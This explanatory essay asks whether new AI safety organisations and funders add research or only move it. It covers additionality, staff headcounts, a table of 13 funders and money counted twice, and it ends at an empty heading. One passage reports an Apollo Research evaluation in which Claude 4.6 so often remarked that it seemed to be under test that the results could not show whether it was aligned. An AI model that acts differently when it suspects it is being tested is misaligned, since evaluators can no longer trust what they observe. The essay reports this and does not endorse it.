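# Do more AI safety organisations and funders mean more research?

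## What would count as adding research rather than moving it?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the technical research into four areas. Risk assessment tests what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development seeks methods for building systems that do what their designers specified. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves, and societal resilience means preparing infrastructure and institutions for failures that still occur. They leave out policy research, but other writers include it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), for example, estimates the whole field at about 1,100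 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time), 500 of them non-technical.

Four kinds of organisation employ these people. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta have research teams. Nonprofits include Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). Universities host groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems or fund and conduct research on their safety. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers from a list that includes all of these. The list also includes the Forecasting Research Institute and a batch of papers from NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, which suggests that the field has no sharp boundary.

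Companies pay for their own teams, and governments pay for their institutes. Nonprofits and many university groups apply to a funder, which decides on grants. The money may belong to a separate donor, who can be a person, a company or a government.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is advertising through *Project Tailwind* for people to found AI safety organisations, arguing that no one has taken on basic problems and that top talent is the bottleneck. These two reasons are slightly in tension. If nobody works on a problem, a new organisation can do research that would otherwise not exist. But if the field is short of skilled people, an obvious source of staff for the new organisation is another safety organisation.

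Research is additional if nobody would have done it without the new organisation or fund. Displacement occurs when money or people move from one safety project to another with no net gain. Both terms come from the appraisal of public spending. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for housing and local growth schemes in England, distinguishes between displacement in which a subsidised firm takes customers from its neighbours and displacement in which it takes their workers, land or capital. A safety institute that hires from a nonprofit is an example of the second kind. The guide also counts activity as additional if it happens earlier, on a larger scale or to a higher standard than it otherwise would, so a study that a new institute finishes three years sooner is a gain even if someone else would eventually have done it.

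### Effort, output and value

"More research" can mean more effort (person-years of work), more output (findings) or more value (how much the findings help to prevent harm). Effort is the easiest of these to count but the furthest from the goal of preventing harm.

Research spending can rise without an equal rise in research effort. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee used American wage data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The supply of scientists responds slowly to demand, so part of any new money goes into higher salaries for people who were already doing research. He estimated that ignoring this effect overstates what research spending achieves by 30 to 50%. That figure is for American science as a whole and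 can't be assumed to hold for AI safety, but the mechanism requires only a shortage of trained people, which Coefficient Giving describes. ITIF's *Five Free-Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) argues that public research attracts private money rather than crowding it out, because companies build on its discoveries. ITIF is a think tank making a case to Congress, but both effects can occur together, since companies can spend more on research even as scientists' wages rise.

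More effort need not produce more findings either. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. The model remarked so often that it seemed to be under test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned (whether it had the goals its developers intended). Apollo did the work, but it didn't answer the question it was meant to answer. In other sciences, too, funding only partly predicts results. *Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of Canadian researchers, found that those with larger grants had more scientific impact, but that differences in funding accounted for at most 28% of the variation in impact.

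As for value, *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* found that laboratories with more money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published more papers, while the average citation score of those papers stayed flat. That is still a gain, because it means more good papers. But citations measure the attention of other scientists, and a safety finding is of little use until somebody who builds or runs an AI system acts on it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. On child sexual abuse material, they call the science comparatively mature and say the main constraint lies in standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Another ten researchers inventing detection methods would raise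 effort and probably output, but children would benefit more if companies used the methods that already exist.

Research can also become more valuable without more effort going into it. A researcher who leaves a university group for an institute with better access to unreleased models may do more useful work there, even though a headcount of the field would not change.

### The accounting, step by step

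The simplest place to start is effort, with deductions for effort that does not turn into useful research:

**net gain = people hired − people taken from other safety work + vacancies refilled from outside − extra overhead − needless duplication**

Overhead is the time and money spent running an organisation or fund, or applying for grants. Coordination time is the time people spend finding out what others are doing and agreeing who does what. Duplication is two groups doing substantially the same work. Only needless duplication belongs in the sum, because repeating a study to check its result is useful.

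The word "extra" before "overhead" matters as well, because every research group needs payroll and a working computer system, and some of that spending helps the research. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* covered 5,143 grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health, with an average surcharge of 47.9% for buildings and administration. Higher surcharges were associated with slightly more publications, about 0.3 more per grant for each 10% increase in the rate. This is a correlation, and richer institutions may have both higher surcharges and more publications, but it is a reason not to count every administrator as a loss.

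Suppose a new institute hires 30 researchers, 15 of them from other safety organisations (all numbers here are invented). In one version, those organisations leave the vacancies empty, and in the other, they fill 10 of them with people from outside the field. Extra overhead takes 10% of the 30 researchers' time, or 3 person-years a year. A fifth of the remaining 27 person-years, or 5.4, is spent needlessly repeating other groups' work.

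| Person-years per year | No vacancies refilled | 10 vacancies refilled |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 30 | 30 |
| Taken from other safety work | −15 | −15 |
| Refilled from outside | 0 | +10 |
| **Gain in people** | **15** | **25** |
| Extra overhead | −3 | −3 |
| Needless duplication | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| **Gain in useful research** | **6.6** | **16.6** |

An announcement of the institute would mention 30 researchers. The field gains between about a fifth and a little over half of that.

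These results assume that the movers' old jobs lost nothing to overhead or repetition. Each departure therefore removes a full person-year of useful research and each replacement restores one, while each person at the new institute adds only 0.72 (90% of their time, less a fifth for repetition). If the old jobs had the same overhead and repetition as the institute, the gains would be 10.8 and 18. Under the original assumption, if 22 of the institute's 30 staff were movers and none of their old jobs were refilled, the field would end up with slightly less useful research than before the institute opened.

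The replacements have to come from outside the field. If a nonprofit fills a vacancy by hiring from a university safety group, the university group then has a vacancy, and this continues until somebody hires a newcomer or gives up on filling the post.

Coordination also takes time from people the institute never hired. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that its arrival took half a day a year from each of the field's 1,100 or so full-time workers, for extra meetings and checking who is doing what. The total would be 550 days, or 2.5 person-years at 220 working days each, which is more than a third of the smaller gain. The calculation also omits something that would increase the gain, which the Homes and Communities Agency calls multiplier effects, the further activity that an intervention sets off. An institute that trains people who later move on, or publishes testing software that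 others use, adds research that isn't counted in its own staff numbers.

The answer depends, sometimes completely, on where one draws the boundary. The agency's guide gives displacement rates for City Challenge, an English urban regeneration programme. For its training and education projects, evaluators judged that 8% of the gain came at the expense of somewhere else within the target area, but 80% came at the expense of somewhere else in the UK. For housing, the figures were 10% and 100%. For AI safety, the equivalent boundaries are a national government's programme, the safety field worldwide, and AI research as a whole. A British institute that hires a researcher from an American safety nonprofit increases the number of safety researchers in Britain but not in the field worldwide. If it hires an engineer from a company's product team, it increases the number of people in safety research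 but not in AI research as a whole.

Across the whole economy, the widest boundary, *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to assume that each job a proposal creates will be filled by someone leaving another job. Anyone who wants to assume otherwise needs compelling evidence and the signature of the department's chief economist. This doesn't show that new safety jobs draw people from other safety work, because the person may have left a job in banking software. But the burden of proof seems about right, and few announcements of new safety organisations come close to meeting it.

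### Nobody sees the field without the new body

Whether an organisation added research depends on what would have happened without it, which is harder to find out than how many people it hired. The Homes and Communities Agency gives the example of an area where employment rises from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 after a public scheme. The scheme added 5,000 jobs if employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, but 15,000 jobs if employment would have fallen to 5,000. Similarly, a count of AI safety researchers doesn't show how many a particular institute added, since interest in AI was growing with or without it.

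The counterfactual problem also applies to the invented example, where all 15 hires from outside the field count as a gain. Five of them might already have decided on a safety career and would have joined another group that spring. The gain falls from 6.6 to 1.6 if the posts they would have taken stayed empty, but remains 6.6 if other newcomers filled them.

So the evidence has to be indirect. Hiring records show where people worked before and whether their old employer replaced them, but not where they would have gone if they had not been hired. Funders' entries and exits are better evidence in principle, because when a funder closes, we can see whether its grantees find other money or stop. But funders rarely close when nothing else is changing. Whatever reduced one donor's fortune may have reduced others' too, in which case it is hard to tell which loss caused any drop in research.

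Comparable fields have better data. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. In the working-paper version, they suggest this is partly because applicants who lose switch to other funding and carry on. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British medical researchers, found no significant difference in publications or citations between winners and losers. But the winners went on to have much higher research income. The losers apparently published as much with less money, which does not fit the idea that they simply replaced the lost grant.

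Both comparisons measure a grant's effect on the person who receives it, which may differ from its effect on the whole field. If a losing applicant gets a grant from a second funder, another applicant may go without, and the field then loses that person's research. A small gap between winners and losers is therefore consistent with a fund adding a full grant's worth of research to its field or adding none.

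## How many AI safety organisations and funders are there, and who holds the money?

The figure of about 1,100 FTEs comes from Stephen McAleese, who compiled two lists of organisations for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* in September 2025. He counted 67 active technical organisations with a total of 604 FTEs, or about nine each. The remaining FTEs work at organisations on his non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. He estimated that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. In 2022 he had estimated that the whole field had 400 people.

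### Who is on the lists

The mean size is nine people, but most of the organisations are smaller. More than half of the active ones in McAleese's technical table have five people or fewer. Six organisations (the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and the interpretability company Goodfire) together have 210 people, over a third of the total. A typical new organisation has a handful of people, so the number of organisations is a poor guide to the amount of research.

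McAleese found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each one worked on safety. His figures are slightly inconsistent. In the text, he counts 70 technical organisations, including some that have closed, with 629 FTEs. The table has 69 rows that add up to 629 FTEs, but its total row lists 70 organisations and 645 FTEs. For non-technical organisations, he gives 49 with 500 FTEs in the text but 45 with 489 in the table. The headcounts differ by less than 3%, which matters much less than who is missing from them.

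McAleese lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTEs, but a commenter from the center put its technical staff at about 18. The commenter also pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation or calling their work safety, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. In an earlier discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had suspected that safety work in universities was growing faster than the new organisations.

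Some of the non-technical figures look too high. McAleese lists 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. McAleese also counts 10 FTEs at the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. The association has no staff and almost no budget, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

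Not all 1,100 people are researchers. The non-technical list has 79 people at advocacy groups, 50 at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and 15 at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The technical list includes 20 people at MATS, a training programme. Training, regulation and grantmaking may all lead to more research, but an estimate of how much research the field does shouldn't include them.

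Company staff are especially hard to count from outside. McAleese counts 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which is consistent with McAleese's figure but also with one several times larger. It is also unclear whether to count Safe Superintelligence, which has an estimated 50 employees and almost no public output. McAleese leaves it out, and including all 50 would raise his technical total by 8%.

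Overall, the technical count is probably too low. The non-technical count could be wrong in either direction.

### Is there a count for 2026?

Over several weeks in spring 2026, a contractor commissioned by MATS tried to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its headcount and annual spending, mostly from public information. The results do not seem to be public yet, but the contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in the year. The data describe the field just before most of 2026's new money arrived, so the report won't show what that money did.

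The contractor's notes explain why such a census is difficult. Many websites consist of a statement about the importance of AI safety and a contact address, with no sign of any work since. One person held senior positions at four organisations, so adding up team pages would count him four times, while contractors, including the one who wrote the notes, aren't listed on any team page. Other organisations work on AI safety only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers in several fields, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk, so anyone counting has to decide whether to include that share of a general research fellowship in the AI safety field.

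*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of events up to June 2026, lists 24 new organisations in 2024, 7 in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Against these 31 foundings, it lists 8 closures or changes of direction over the same period. The absence of foundings in 2026 is more likely a gap in the data than a halt in the field. The compiler warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly the dataset covers each year. McAleese gave a similar explanation for the flattening at the end of his own curves, because he was writing in September, before the year's later foundings. Many of the same names appear in both sources, so the two counts may not be independent.

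Mergers and changes of mission also affect the counts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, which McAleese records as a closure on one list and a founding on the other. Timaeus, a research group with 8 FTEs on his technical list, has since merged with a new organisation called Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Timaeus will therefore drop out of the next count, even if all its staff stayed.

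### Organisations and people rise together by construction

McAleese's growth rates don't show that new organisations bring people into the field, even though the numbers of organisations and people grew at almost the same speed. His table has only one headcount for each organisation, alongside the year it began, so he drew the curve by assuming that every organisation had its present staff from the start. Google DeepMind therefore counts as 30 safety researchers in 2010, its founding year, and the table implies 108 technical FTEs across the field in 2016. McAleese has accepted that his early figures are too high.

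Under this assumption, the headcount can rise from one year to the next only when somebody founds an organisation. If an existing group hires ten people, its figure also rises for every past year. The two curves were therefore almost bound to rise together, whatever actually happened.

The assumption also affects how much the field seems to have grown. McAleese estimated 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025, which looks like a doubling. Applying the 2025 table to 2022, using the founding dates, gives 386 for 2022 instead of 300. So 86 of the 304 added FTEs come from changes in the list and the method. The other 218 are the 243 FTEs at organisations founded in 2023 or later, minus 25 at three organisations that closed in 2024.

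Even accurate annual headcounts would not show whether new organisations increase the number of people working on safety. New organisations may attract people who would otherwise have worked on something else. People who had already decided to work on safety may found organisations because they need somewhere to do it. Or progress in AI may bring in both money and people, with the organisations following. A new organisation on the list can also be an existing team under a new name. METR, listed with 31 people and a founding date of 2023, began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center.

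### Thirteen funders

The 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most usable figures on money. It lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a platform where people propose projects publicly and donors fund them. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic funder, formerly Open Philanthropy | 409 | 1,000 |
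| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund active in Europe and Asia | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organiser of grant rounds for wealthy donors | 35 | 64 |
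| Lightcone Commons | New platform for joint grant rounds | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers's grant programme | no figure | 10 |
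| Manifund | Public funding and regranting platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Longview mostly recommends grants that its clients then pay for. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Lightcone Commons' $45 million is what it expects from its first round alone. Manifund roughly estimated GTR's annual amount from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years. The figures for AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences are partly estimates.

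The 2026 column is also a forecast, and this year's forecasts have been poor. SFF estimated $14–28 million for its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. The organisers of Lightcone Commons originally expected a first round of $15–25 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate, and it may be too high. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of these grants.

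Manifund omits what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on their institutes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says governments have given more than philanthropists since about 2023, but it counts only individually recorded grants, which total about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving says it committed more than that in 2025 alone, so the comparison looks unreliable.

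There are more than thirteen funders in total. Manifund also runs Trace, a grants database. When Manifund published *Announcing Trace* in August 2026, the database listed more than 700 funders, 1,800 recipients and $2.8 billion in grants going back to 2003. By November it listed more than 800 funders and $3.5 billion. Some of the increase must be new grants and some must be old grants that Manifund had only just added, but the totals don't show how much of each.

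A database as broad as Trace will include donors who matter very little to the field as a whole. One of its sources is the giving record of a private individual, Jeff Kaufman. Manifund also warns that an AI system assigned most of the cause labels, which may be wrong, and that the totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. Trace is good for looking up who has funded whom, but the 13-row table is better for seeing who holds the money.

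### The effective number of funders

A count of 13 treats the Transformative AI Fund and Coefficient Giving as equals, though one expects to give 250 times as much as the other. The effective number of funders corrects for this. Take each funder's share of the total, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the result:

**effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …)**

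If two funders each hold half the money, the result is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Squaring the shares gives more weight to the larger ones, so if one funder holds 90% and the other 10%, the result is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, close to having a single funder.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving accounted for 72% of the listed money, and seven other funders accounted for the rest. The effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares, was 1.85, so the money was slightly more concentrated than it would have been with two equal funders. For 2026, Coefficient's expected share falls to 54% and the effective number rises to 3.03.

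How far can one trust that rise? The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Coefficient's share | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 as listed | 72% | 1.85 |
| 2025, with Coefficient's own figure of $351m | 69% | 2.00 |
| 2026 as listed | 54% | 3.03 |
| 2026, without Astralis and GTR | 57% | 2.71 |
| 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation at $130m | 58% | 2.76 |
| 2026, with nothing from the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.40 |

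Astralis and GTR were already making grants by 2025 but have no figure for that year, so including them only in 2026 makes the field appear to diversify faster than it did. The OpenAI Foundation makes a bigger difference, because more than half of the increase in the effective number of funders would disappear if its grants slipped into 2027. In every version, though, the effective number rises, and the 13 funders are equivalent to roughly two or three.

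The calculation treats every funder as independent, but some of them share donors. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is also paying for nearly half of SFF's 2026 round.

The number also covers the whole pool of money, but applicants can apply for only part of it. Manifund marks six of the 13 as open to general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient has open calls in some areas but finds most of its grants through its own research. Funders also differ in grant size. In 2025 Coefficient's 232 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's 144 projects averaged about $41,000. A new institute that needs $50 million has very few funders to ask, compared with perhaps several for a researcher who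 needs $30,000.

### Money that appears twice

Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact in 2025. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety and also makes grants. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth a total of $9.15 million, almost all in 2026.

Suppose Coefficient gives BlueDot $100,000 and BlueDot passes $60,000 of it to people changing careers. Coefficient reports $100,000 in grants and BlueDot reports $60,000. Anyone who adds the two gets $160,000, although only $100,000 left a donor's account. Adding both years of Manifund's table double-counts money in the same way, because Coefficient's grant is in the 2025 column and BlueDot's grants are in the 2026 column.

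Nobody outside BlueDot can tell how much of the $9.15 million came from Coefficient. The $25.6 million was for general support, which can pay for courses and salaries as well as grants, and BlueDot's chief executive says BlueDot has raised $71 million in total. But even if every dollar BlueDot grants in 2026 came from Coefficient, the overlap would be $11 million in a two-year total of $2.4 billion, or less than 0.5%. Manifund is right that counting money twice in this way doesn't change the overall amounts much.

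Transfers between funders make more difference to the number of funders and to the smaller rows. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career development and transition funding over to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. This makes BlueDot look like a growing new funder, but part of that growth is a programme that Coefficient used to run. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund in 2025 and $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026. If Manifund includes these in its own totals, as its warning about repeats implies, they make up about 30% of the $5.9 million it gave in 2025 and 39% of the $7.05 million it had given in 2026 by 1 November. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is putting about $0.9 million into its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Each of those sums can be counted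 twice, once when the old fund pays it out and again when the new one grants it.

### Coefficient Giving's own totals

Coefficient Giving holds more than half the money, so the way it counts its grants affects every figure for the field. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other ways of bringing people in) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

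Coefficient's public grants database shows $324.3 million for 2025 under the fund called Navigating Transformative AI, which is less than Coefficient's own total of $351 million. Manifund arrived at $409 million by adding $85.0 million from a second fund, for global catastrophic risks. All three figures are defensible, depending on which programmes one includes. Coefficient's description of its $351 million doesn't mention AI policy, for example, and the second fund isn't limited to AI.

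The gap is much wider for 2026. The database so far lists $287 million for the two funds, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. Manifund found that several of the largest grants, worth at least $240 million in total, were missing from the database: $160 million to Resolution for alignment research, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Older entries also change. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

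A commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient says it is giving Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a Coefficient grant of $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third of that, so it is probably the first annual instalment. Redwood's grant covers two years. A good part of the $1 billion will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later, so dividing it by the number of researchers in 2026 would not give that year's budget per head.

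Still, Coefficient's commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026, while McAleese's trend for technical staff is 21% a year. His trend is unreliable and nobody has published a headcount for 2026, so the workforce may have grown much faster. But unless it has nearly tripled too, Coefficient is committing more money per person than it did a year ago. Some of this money will buy computing power, which can make each researcher more productive. Some will go to pay, since Coefficient is encouraging grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for the best candidates. That may draw people from AI companies' product teams, or it may raise the pay of researchers who already work on safety, much as Goolsbee found that higher American research spending raised researchers' pay.

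## Does a new fund bring new money?

A new fund can make grants without adding any money to AI safety. Its donors may have moved the money from another safety fund, or the new fund may pay for a project that another funder would have supported anyway. In the second case, the effect depends on what the other funder does with the money it saves.

Suppose fund A gives $2 million to a project that funder B would otherwise have given $1.5 million. B can then spend its $1.5 million on other safety projects or on something else, such as global health.

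**new money for safety = A's grant − money A's donors took from other safety work − money B saved + savings that B spends on other safety work**

| $ million | B spends all its savings on safety | B spends a third on safety | B spends none on safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A's grant | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Money B saved | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B's other safety grants | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| **New money for safety** | **2.0** | **1.0** | **0.5** |

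The table assumes that all of A's money is new. If A's donors moved $0.5 million of it from another safety fund, each total falls by that amount, and the total in the last column falls to zero. B may also hold its savings for a later year, which would only delay the research.

Even in the first column, A mainly adds whatever B funds with the money it saves, because the project A paid for would have gone ahead on a smaller scale without A. B presumably liked its new project less, since it had not chosen it before. So a new fund that picks the most obvious projects in the field mostly adds projects that were another funder's lower priorities.

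There seem to be decent small projects that still need funding. A new initiative called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, an average of about $30,000 each, in a round that closed in July 2026. According to Manifund, which houses the initiative, reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. A funder with $20 million to spend may not find good uses for it as easily.

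When two funders on the platform Lightcone Commons want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. If a funder with $10 million and a funder with $2 million both want to give a project $100,000, the first pays about $83,300 and the second about $16,700. The larger funder would otherwise have paid the full $100,000, so it saves $16,700, which goes to the next project in its order of preference. This is the case in the first column of the table, as long as the larger funder keeps its total at $10 million. But funders can see how they would split the cost before they commit any money, and they can reduce their totals until the round ends.

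### Who pays for the new funds of 2026?

Lightcone Commons started mainly with donors and funds that were already active in AI safety. The tentative list of funders at its launch in July 2026 totalled about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which began as a spin-off from it, offered about $2 million each. These four account for nearly four-fifths of the total. Two anonymous donors, who may or may not be new to the field, offered at least $5 million between them. The platform now expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, but it now publishes individual amounts only for the two funds, so outsiders can't tell where the other $20 million or so is coming from.

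Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on other funders providing another $10 million. This discourages displacement, because the fund could lose his contribution if other donors hold back. But he might have given the $10 million through another fund if the condition had failed. In that case, the condition may have brought in other people's money without adding any of his own.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a clearer breakdown by donor. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn was the only donor behind the 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million. In the 2026 main round, Tallinn is giving $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, for a total of $63.13 million. Moskovitz accounts for the whole increase, because Tallinn's contribution fell slightly.

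But Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. If the $29 million would otherwise have gone to Coefficient's AI work, SFF's larger round changes who chooses the grants but not how much the field receives. Coefficient's commitments are rising steeply this year, so there is no sign that he is cutting back. But a $29 million cut wouldn't be visible in Coefficient's totals, because it is less than 3% of the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit.

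Jaan Tallinn has previously funded grants through both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported a total of $21.29 million for an earlier round, which at Tallinn's request included $9.62 million in grants that Lightspeed had recommended. Anyone counting funders would have counted two, but the second did not necessarily add money.

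A new fund can still increase what an existing donor gives. A speaker on the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* argues that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), won Moskovitz's trust by explaining his decisions in public, and that Moskovitz gave much more as a result. This is the speaker's interpretation of Moskovitz's motives, but if it is right, a new fund that earns a donor's trust may get money the donor would otherwise have kept.

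### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, got all its starting money from its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, mostly to individuals and small projects. When it closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left. Its managers assigned about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the new fund. The closure helped start two new funding vehicles but added no money to the field.

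The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the closure. The fund's outgoing head recalls that few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, whereas several now have large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. He also says that the legal and reputational worries of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, affected which grants he would consider. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time. He and his colleagues also thought they could do more good elsewhere, for example at Lightcone Commons.

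If other funders now support most of the same work, neither closing the fund nor replacing it makes much difference to the field. EA Funds, which runs the replacement, argues that there is still a gap because many institutional funders don't make grants as small as $25,000, and a first grant of that size often decides whether a pilot project happens. This argument has some merit, but the gap has narrowed. BlueDot Impact's 1,276 grants average about $7,200, and it now offers up to $200,000 to people starting new projects.

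The new fund also has to find donors. The old one gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. The $4 million that Manifund lists for 2026 is mostly the old fund's remaining balance, and only about $0.9 million of that balance goes to the new fund. The old fund's supporters may not give to the new one. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't use its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to judge a fund with a different team and remit. Some of the old fund's donors may instead give to other safety groups or stop giving to AI safety.

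### Donors with new money

Jan Beckers, the German investor behind the GTR AI Safety Fund, is a better example of someone bringing in new money. The €50 million he pledged in September 2026 comes from his own fortune rather than from another safety fund. But the foundation behind the fund dates from 2023 and had already supported Apollo Research and several smaller groups, so part of the €50 million may pay for grants he would have made anyway.

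OpenAI valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press story. The nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI-related causes without saying when it would spend the money, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. Only part of that $1 billion is for AI safety, because it also covers medical research and AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. By late September, according to Manifund, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

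This money is almost certainly new to the field. It is harder to say whether each grant adds research, because the foundation had not published its list of AI resilience grants by 1 November 2026. The list would show, for example, how many recipients Coefficient already supports. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the two funders choose some of the same issues and compare notes. Comparing notes helps them avoid paying for the same thing twice. It also lets Coefficient withdraw from a project when it knows that the foundation will pay. The effect then depends, as in the example, on what Coefficient does with the money it saves.

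Some of the foundation's grantmakers already worked in the field. Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation. Schmidt has not named a successor. By November it had not announced any winners from its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals, though decisions on two were due in the summer. His departure may not have contributed to the delay, but a new funder can slow an existing funder's grants by hiring its staff.

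Promised money also sometimes fails to arrive. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund says that this does not seem to have happened and that the figure is no longer on the fund's website.

### The FTX Future Fund

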